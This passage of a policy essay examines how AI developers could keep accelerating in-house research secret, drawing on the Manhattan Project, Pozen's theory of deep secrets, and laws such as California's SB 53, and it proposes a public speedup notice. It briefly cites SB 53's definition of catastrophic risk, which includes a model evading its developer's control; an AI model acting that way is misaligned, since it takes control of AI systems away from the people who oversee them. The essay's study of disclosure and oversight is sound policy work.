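Fenster limits his argument to the US government, and it applies only partly to a company. A company cannot charge a leaker with espionage, but it also has no internal opposition party and is not subject to freedom of information law. More importantly, Fenster accepts that officials can delay disclosure even when they cannot prevent it. The *New York Times* knew about the Bush administration's warrantless wiretapping for a year before it published the story. A delay of a year may be long enough if the secret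 matters most while people can still influence a decision.

The Guatemalan case also shows that a secret may last longest among the people most entitled to know it. Information about the American role was available immediately in Guatemala and Western Europe. It became more widely known in the United States only from the 1970s on, through incidental disclosures and requests for records.

### Who knew about the atomic bomb

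Kokotajlo draws a similar lesson from the Manhattan Project, which he says stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He adds that its leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. Records from the time largely support the comparison, although Congress knew more than he implies.

In 1944 Congress approved $800 million for the Manhattan Project, and only seven or eight of its members knew what the money was for. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the *New York Times* congressional reporter Catie Edmondson, describes how this worked. Officials placed the money under the heading "expediting production" and asked congressional leaders to discourage questions. They telephoned one senator an hour before a briefing to invite him, and told him not to tell even his staff where he was going. Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of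 the House, later recalled seeing one of the informed congressmen talking to a reporter. The reporter did not write about the project after Rayburn said that a good American wouldn't.

Many other members knew that something was going on. In February 1945 the under secretary of war, Robert Patterson, wrote in a memorandum to his superior that about 120,000 people worked at the project's sites, and that members of Congress had heard a good deal from their constituents, including rumours of great waste (Patterson, 1945). They were becoming restless because they could find out nothing officially. Patterson had told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project was vital to winning the war and had already cost $1.2 billion, but had refused to answer several other questions.

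Albert Engel, a Republican who sat on another appropriations subcommittee, would not accept this and threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson met Engel and two colleagues, and told them that this was the War Department's most secret project and that he himself did not know its nature. He then recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of the department's spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being. According to Edmondson, Engel kept asking and eventually got permission to visit the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

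So by early 1945 the project was a shallow secret for much of Congress when described as an enormous undertaking that the army would not explain, but still a deep secret when described as a bomb made from uranium or plutonium. Its size had revealed its existence but not its purpose, much as a data centre's does today. Knowing that there was a secret helped Engel, as Scheppele would predict, because he could complain and bargain. He obtained figures for roads and housing, but no say over the weapon.

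Classified information from the project also reached unauthorized people in more than 1,500 cases, according to the official history, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most of these leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 investigators looked into several clergymen in the South who had preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

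Pozen expects people to put such fragments together, but nobody outside the project seems to have done so publicly before Hiroshima. Wartime censorship helped, and so did patriotism, which, according to the official history, mattered more than the threat of punishment. An AI company in peacetime has less of both, so the secrecy of the bomb is weak evidence that a company could keep a secret as well among as many people.

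The Soviet Union had a spy inside the Manhattan Project, so it did not have to rely on careless talk. Britain sent scientists to every project facility, according to the US Department of Energy's official history (2010), and the spy, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, was one of them. He gave the Soviets a description of the plutonium bomb before the Americans had tested it, and the first Soviet bomb, exploded in 1949, closely copied that design. When President Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin showed little surprise. Kokotajlo's remark that Stalin knew more about the project than Congress did is therefore fair for nearly all members of Congress.

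A rival government has spies, money and experts who know what to look for, while an ordinary citizen or legislator has none of these. AI developers face the same imbalance. *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns that unreleased models are tempting targets for foreign adversaries. Once a rival has the information, keeping it from the public no longer protects a lead over that rival. It may still protect a lead over others, as the Manhattan Project's secrecy may have done with Germany and Japan.

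Secrecy also led the Americans to overestimate German progress. Edmondson says that officials went to Congress in 1944 partly because they feared the Germans were moving faster. The Germans were in fact far from building a bomb, but according to the Department of Energy's history, the Allies' fears lasted until an intelligence mission in 1944. Developers that hide their progress from one another could likewise end up racing because they overestimate how far their competitors have got.

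### Would there be a sudden jump to hide?

Some sceptics think the scenario is unlikely because it requires a sudden leap in AI progress. If progress speeds up gradually, there will be evidence along the way, as there was in 2026. Each improvement in the models may also bring a smaller practical benefit, and cheap models may be good enough for much of the work, so even a large technical lead would be worth less than it sounds.

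One reply is that progress can be gradual inside a company and look sudden from outside. Suppose a developer makes one unit of progress a month and releases a model every six months, so customers see improvements of six units at a time. If the pace rises steadily to four units a month, the staff will see a little more progress each month. Customers will soon see jumps of 24 units, and just before each release they will be 24 units behind.

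A much larger acceleration would also need far more research labour. On the assumptions behind the earlier table, doubling overall progress takes nine times the labour, quadrupling it takes 49 times, and making it ten times as fast takes 361 times. Agents could supply this labour, but they and the experiments they run need computing power. A company might have to take some of that computing power away from paying customers, whose complaints and cancelled subscriptions would be a clue. The assumptions are crude, though, and agents that chose better experiments could achieve the same speed with less labour.

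METR's findings do not clearly support either side. They make further acceleration more plausible, because the evaluators saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. Mowshowitz observes that the doubling came several months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's group published, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He allows that bottlenecks could still appear or that the results could matter less than people expect. Lorica cautions that the findings may not apply to more complicated work. METR reports that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers are both very uncertain how to interpret the evidence.

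Kokotajlo also suggests that secrecy would be difficult if the best way to train AGI turns out to be learning from millions of conversations with customers, since a company could not do that in secret. He does not expect this to be the best method if AGI arrives within a few years.

Sceptics also point out that only the largest developers could manage such a jump, so governments would know which companies to watch. This is a good reason to think a totally unsuspected AGI project is unlikely, but it is less reassuring about speed. A developer that everyone believes is moving twice as fast as before could move four times as fast for half a year, and outsiders might still rely on the old figure even if they knew which company to watch.

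## Can rules reveal that a secret exists without revealing its content?

Outsiders who rely on an old speedup factor have no obvious reason to ask for a new one, and much of the law on openness works only when somebody asks for information. For example, a journalist requests records under the Freedom of Information Act, or a citizen sues and demands documents. Pozen calls these mechanisms reactive. They all require "prerequisite knowledge" of what to ask for, so they can uncover a shallow secret but not a deep one.

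Letting people make vaguer requests would not help much. Pozen expects the results would quickly overwhelm both the agencies and the people asking. He also thinks the Act may push some officials towards deeper secrecy to escape its reach. Lawsuits have the same weakness, although documents that a judge forces the government to release on one subject may reveal something unexpected about another.

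### Reports that nobody has to request

Pozen would put the burden on the secret's keeper instead. American presidents already have to report to Congress every year on dozens of subjects, and also whenever they take certain actions, such as arming a foreign government. The reports are usually public, sometimes with a classified annex. A president can break such a rule without anyone finding out, but doing so is illegal, which puts Congress and the courts in a stronger position if they learn of it.

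Legislators who impose such duties cannot list in advance everything that may matter. If they demand too much detail, reporting takes up officials' time, produces more than anyone has time to read, and may expose things that officials have good reason to hide. Pozen therefore suggests making officials disclose what types of activity they have undertaken, why, and under what procedures and legal authority, but not the particulars. An AI developer could similarly report how much faster its research is going and how it measured this, without describing the methods that sped it up.

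The details of a secret can go to a small body instead of the public. Under a 2008 law, four congressional committees get copies of the surveillance court's significant interpretations of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, while the public is guaranteed only aggregate statistics. But a small body can be weak. The Bush administration often briefed only the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of the House and Senate and of their intelligence committees, and tried to stop them from sharing what they heard even with colleagues and staff who had security clearance. These briefings led to little resistance. Pozen thinks the simplest and most important reform would be to let cleared staff attend. A regulator that received a developer's forecasts would likewise need people who understood them and some way to act on what it found.

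Officials should also disclose how they interpret the rules that bind them, because what a president believes he may do often indicates what he will do. Pozen cites Kitrosser's proposal that the president publish a notice whenever he changes, suspends or waives a published executive order. For AI developers, the closest equivalent to such an order is the published safety policy. Anthropic's threshold depends partly on how much acceleration the company expects, so a new reading of "expects" could matter as much as a new policy. Rules could require a developer to announce when it decides that a threshold applies and when it changes how it interprets one. Anthropic put its decision in a share-sale filing, where few people outside finance would look for it.

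Pozen's most ambitious suggestion is a register like the ones kept by Swedish government departments, which list the documents they produce, apart from internal working drafts, but can still withhold any of them. A developer's register might have an entry for a forecast of research speed, dated September 2026 and marked as withheld, which a reader could then request by name. METR's table of missing evidence did something similar for one audit, but could include only what METR had seen. A register would also make it harder for a record to disappear. Pozen offers a simpler version that lists only the types of documents a department produces, and thinks even a register open only to other officials would help.

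When public disclosure is not possible, he wants officials to tell Congress. If they cannot do that, they should tell other agencies, and failing that, more people in their own agency. Similarly, a developer that cannot tell the public would tell a regulator. If it cannot do that, it would tell an outside evaluator, and failing that, its own board and safety staff.

### What existing laws reveal about in-house use

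The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) comes closest to requiring such reports. It applies mainly to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models in-house. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use, about every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

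| What a large developer must produce | Who receives it | What the public learns about in-house use |
|---|---|---|
| A framework for managing catastrophic risk | Everyone | The company's general approach |
| A report on each new model it releases | Everyone | Little about models that it never releases |
| Summaries of risk assessments for in-house use | The Office of Emergency Services | That the law requires them |
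| Reports of critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2027 |

The summaries are confidential, only staff with a specific need to know may read them, and nobody can get them under the state's public records law. The annual public report covers incidents, not the summaries, and the clause that lets the office pass reports to the legislature and the governor mentions only incident reports and reports from employees. Anyone who reads the statute knows that summaries should exist, so their content is a shallow secret. But the statute does not require anyone to tell the public whether a particular company has sent one, or on what schedule.

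A draft of the law from summer 2025 had a clause on publishing assessments of in-house use, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025). Later amendments removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential, according to a staff analysis for the California Legislature. The reason given in the final law is that the summaries may contain information that could threaten public safety. That is a reason to withhold parts of a summary, but hardly a reason to withhold the date the state received it.

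The law does require a form of second-order disclosure elsewhere. When a developer redacts a document that the law makes it publish, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full version for five years. This rule doesn't cover changes of wording, like the one that hid Anthropic's doubt in August. SB 53 separately forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

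None of these documents has to contain a speedup factor. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control, causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Faster research may make such incidents more likely, but it is not on the list, so a company could comply fully without telling the state that its rate of progress had doubled.

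New York's RAISE Act is unlikely to change this much. MultiState (2025) described the bill as similar to California's SB 53 before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. Hochul had first agreed with legislators to bring it closer to the California law, and its main duties are due to begin in 2027.

In Europe, companies give the fuller documents to officials. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's duty to publish with the EU AI Act, under which companies make similar disclosures directly to regulators. Companies can show they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework California requires and the public summary of the company's safety framework under the European code. A European reader who knows it is a summary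 can infer that a fuller version exists, but learns less about particular events, such as the takeover of the German wiki.

### Proposals to track acceleration

OpenAI wants the law to go further. Its June blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), described early signs of recursive self-improvement in existing systems. According to a summary quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to treat the subject as urgent and to develop standards for independent assessments that would give policymakers "ongoing visibility". Legislators could get that visibility through confidential briefings while voters learned nothing, whereas the tracking OpenAI called for in September was to be *public*. The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks, so a weak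 federal version could leave the public with less than California provides now.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the blueprint for presenting a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites as a list of obligations. For example, companies cannot file comparable public tracking reports until somebody has decided what they should measure and against which baseline. Meanwhile, OpenAI has continued to report voluntarily, publishing a second set of measurements on November 18, divided into research inputs, process and outputs. This is useful practice for a future rule, but the company can stop at any time.

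In the AI Futures Project essay that warned of secret AGI, Kokotajlo first proposes that chief executives publicly promise not to train AGI in secret or secretly use AI to build ever better AI. They would also state that doing either would be unsafe and unethical if it turned out to be possible. An executive who thinks the scenario is far-fetched gives up nothing by making this promise, so a refusal would be informative.

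Kokotajlo would then add duties that begin when a company's models reach a certain level, such as an agreed score on particular benchmarks. The company would publish the best results of its in-house models on every capability of interest. It would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to all the models it was still using internally, and keep an up-to-date public explanation of why it believed it was not endangering people. Employees could criticise that explanation online without asking the company first. He wants to make it impossible for a company to build AGI in secret without breaking its word.

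He also recommends proposals he made with Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI. In a 2024 essay for *Time*, the two suggested that developers tell the public when they first observe a major new capability in-house, publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, publish their safety arguments, and protect whistleblowers. Kokotajlo and Ball disagree about how much to regulate AI, so their agreement suggests that people can support disclosure without supporting much other AI regulation.

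A trigger based on capability suits acceleration better than one based on release, because a company may do its fastest research with models it never sells. But only the company knows when a private model has passed the agreed score. The benchmark may also become saturated, as METR found with some of the benchmarks it used. A fixed reporting date is easier to check, since outsiders can see when a report is late. A good rule would probably combine a capability trigger with a fixed date.

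### Announcing a flaw without naming it

Events in early December 2026 suggest how people react to such a notice. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say which algorithms were affected, how they found the weaknesses, or exactly when.

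Outsiders still learned that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and that they do not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers). They also learned that the companies had told the government, consulted it about what to disclose and when, and were moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule. A bank's security staff could act on this without knowing the mathematics, because they knew which type of encryption to adopt.

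*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes rumours that AI was close to solving a famous computer science problem with large implications for encryption. On Monday of that week, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately because of discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to it. As The Rupture Brief (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed*, the agency called these discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but a second statement that day, from the agency and two other federal bodies, denied any immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

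Even security experts struggled to tell how serious the matter was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. An official told Axios that people did not need to hoard food.

Partial disclosure is not to blame for all of this, because the rumours came first and the official notices contradicted each other. The joint statement was more careful. It specified what was not affected and separated the new findings from Anthropic's announcement on Monday. But it did not mention whether elliptic-curve mathematics was affected, which was important to bitcoin owners because they prove that they own their coins with signatures based on it. The Rupture Brief reports that bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 on the day of the statement and had lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

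The companies also alerted attackers that there are weaknesses to look for and that AI can find them. Anthropic and OpenAI judged this worthwhile because adversaries might make similar discoveries anyway. Because the companies withheld the dates, outsiders cannot work out how long the findings had been a deep secret or whether the warning could have come sooner. An approximate date, such as the month of the first discovery, would not obviously have helped an attacker.

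### A sample notice

A notice about acceleration could be short. The example below is for an imaginary developer that measures the speed of its overall AI progress, not the productivity of its researchers.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Factor | Between 1.5 and 2.5 times the baseline. The company thinks a higher figure is unlikely but possible. |
| Baseline | The fastest pace the company sustained for a year before AI gave its researchers significant help, which was in 2024 |
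| Date | Estimated on September 30, 2026, for the previous six months, and published on October 15 |
| Evidence withheld | Test results and forecasts for two unreleased models, estimates of algorithmic progress, and records of how much computing power went to experiments |
| Reason | Competitors could use the details to speed up their own research |
| Who has seen the evidence | The board, the head of safety, a named outside evaluator and a named government agency |

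The factor is a range because the evidence doesn't support a precise figure. The endpoints matter because if one band ended at 2 and the next began there, a company with an estimate of 1.97 could report the lower band, and readers would be no better off than they were with Anthropic's public report in August. A band from 1.5 to 2.5 puts 2, the level at which people may want to act, in the middle, so the company doesn't have to decide which side of 2 it is really on.

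Naming the people who have seen the evidence lets outsiders judge how varied that group is, which is one of Pozen's measures of a secret's depth. The description "an independent expert" would not be enough, since it could refer to a consultant who depends on the company for most of her income. The list of names also gives a legislator several people to question.

The company would publish the notice every three months, whether or not anything had changed, so that its appearance would not start a rumour. It would publish an extra one within about two weeks of moving to a higher band, because a lot can happen in three months if progress is several times faster than usual. The agency would receive a fuller version with the withheld evidence attached.

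### Would rivals race harder?

At today's speeds, developers have little reason to fear that such a notice would encourage competitors to spend more on automated research by revealing how well it works. Anthropic and OpenAI already voluntarily publish more revealing figures, and the notice contains nothing about how to copy their methods. Kokotajlo adds that company leaders and officials tend to exaggerate the harm of openness.

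The objection would be stronger if a company suddenly reached ten times its old pace. Its rivals might not have believed this was possible, and the news could lead them to take risks they would otherwise avoid. But legislators would also need the news most in that case. One compromise would be to tell the government at once and the public a few weeks later, with the delay fixed in law so the company could not extend it. The public would still lose those weeks, when it could have had a say.

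### False reassurance

People may also take a vague notice as a sign that somebody is dealing with the matter, though the cryptography warnings suggest that vagueness can instead frighten people more than the facts would. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball quotes an early example of such a notice. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it announced that many of its researchers and engineers described their job as fundamentally different from what it had been two months earlier. Readers learned that something had changed, but not whether research was going 5 percent faster or twice as fast.

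A range and a baseline solve part of this problem, because they let readers compare one notice with the next. The company should also have to say whether it thinks its estimate is more likely to be too high or too low. But a reader may still take "1.5 to 2.5" as a sign that the research is under control, when it means only that someone has measured its speed. A notice about speed does not show whether the research is safe, so it should not take a form that suggests it does, such as a rating or a seal of approval.

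### Breaches that nobody sees

A company that lies is harder to deal with. If it reports an acceleration factor of 2 when the real one is 4, its notice looks just like an honest one. The lie also makes the secret deeper, as any broken promise to disclose does.

Penalties help only if companies fear them. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For the smallest company the law counts as large, one fine is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A fine that small would hardly deter a developer that expected to gain a few months' lead by staying silent.

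Employees are a better safeguard. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they tell the attorney general or federal authorities that they have reasonable cause to believe their employer has broken the act. If the act required a speedup notice, the protection would cover them when they reported a false one. It would make sense to extend it to the researchers who produce the estimate, since they would be the first to know if a notice was false. The rule that companies must keep unredacted documents for five years would also help if it applied to the evidence behind a notice. Somebody could then check old notices against the records, and executives would have to consider that when writing new ones.

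These safeguards make a false notice riskier, but they would not reliably stop a handful of executives determined to deceive. Pozen argues that a duty on governments still makes secrecy less attractive, even if outsiders might never learn of a breach. The same seems true for developers. At present, a company that says nothing about its speed has usually broken no rule, so an employee who objects has less to report.

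### Choosing a flattering number

A company could also follow the rule and still mislead people through its choice of measure. OpenAI describes its measurements as preliminary and notes that the easiest indicators to collect, such as the amount of code, are hard to interpret. Measures closer to real progress are harder to develop and validate. The results of METR's analyses of Anthropic's data differed so widely that a company free to choose among such methods could put itself in almost any band.

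It is also unclear which band a developer would want to report. Before a share sale, it may want investors to think its research is advancing quickly, but it may prefer to look slow when a legislature is debating new limits. If the law attached a penalty or a compulsory pause to a particular factor, the developer would be even more tempted to stay just below it. This is a reason to keep the notice separate from such consequences at first, and to treat a high factor as grounds for asking questions.

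The regulator can also make companies commit to a method before they know the result. A company that wanted to change its method would have to announce the change and publish figures from both methods for, say, a year. An outside evaluator with access to the evidence could report whether other reasonable methods would have put the company in a different band. These measures would not make the number exact, but they would make it harder to manipulate without leaving a trace that someone could ask about.
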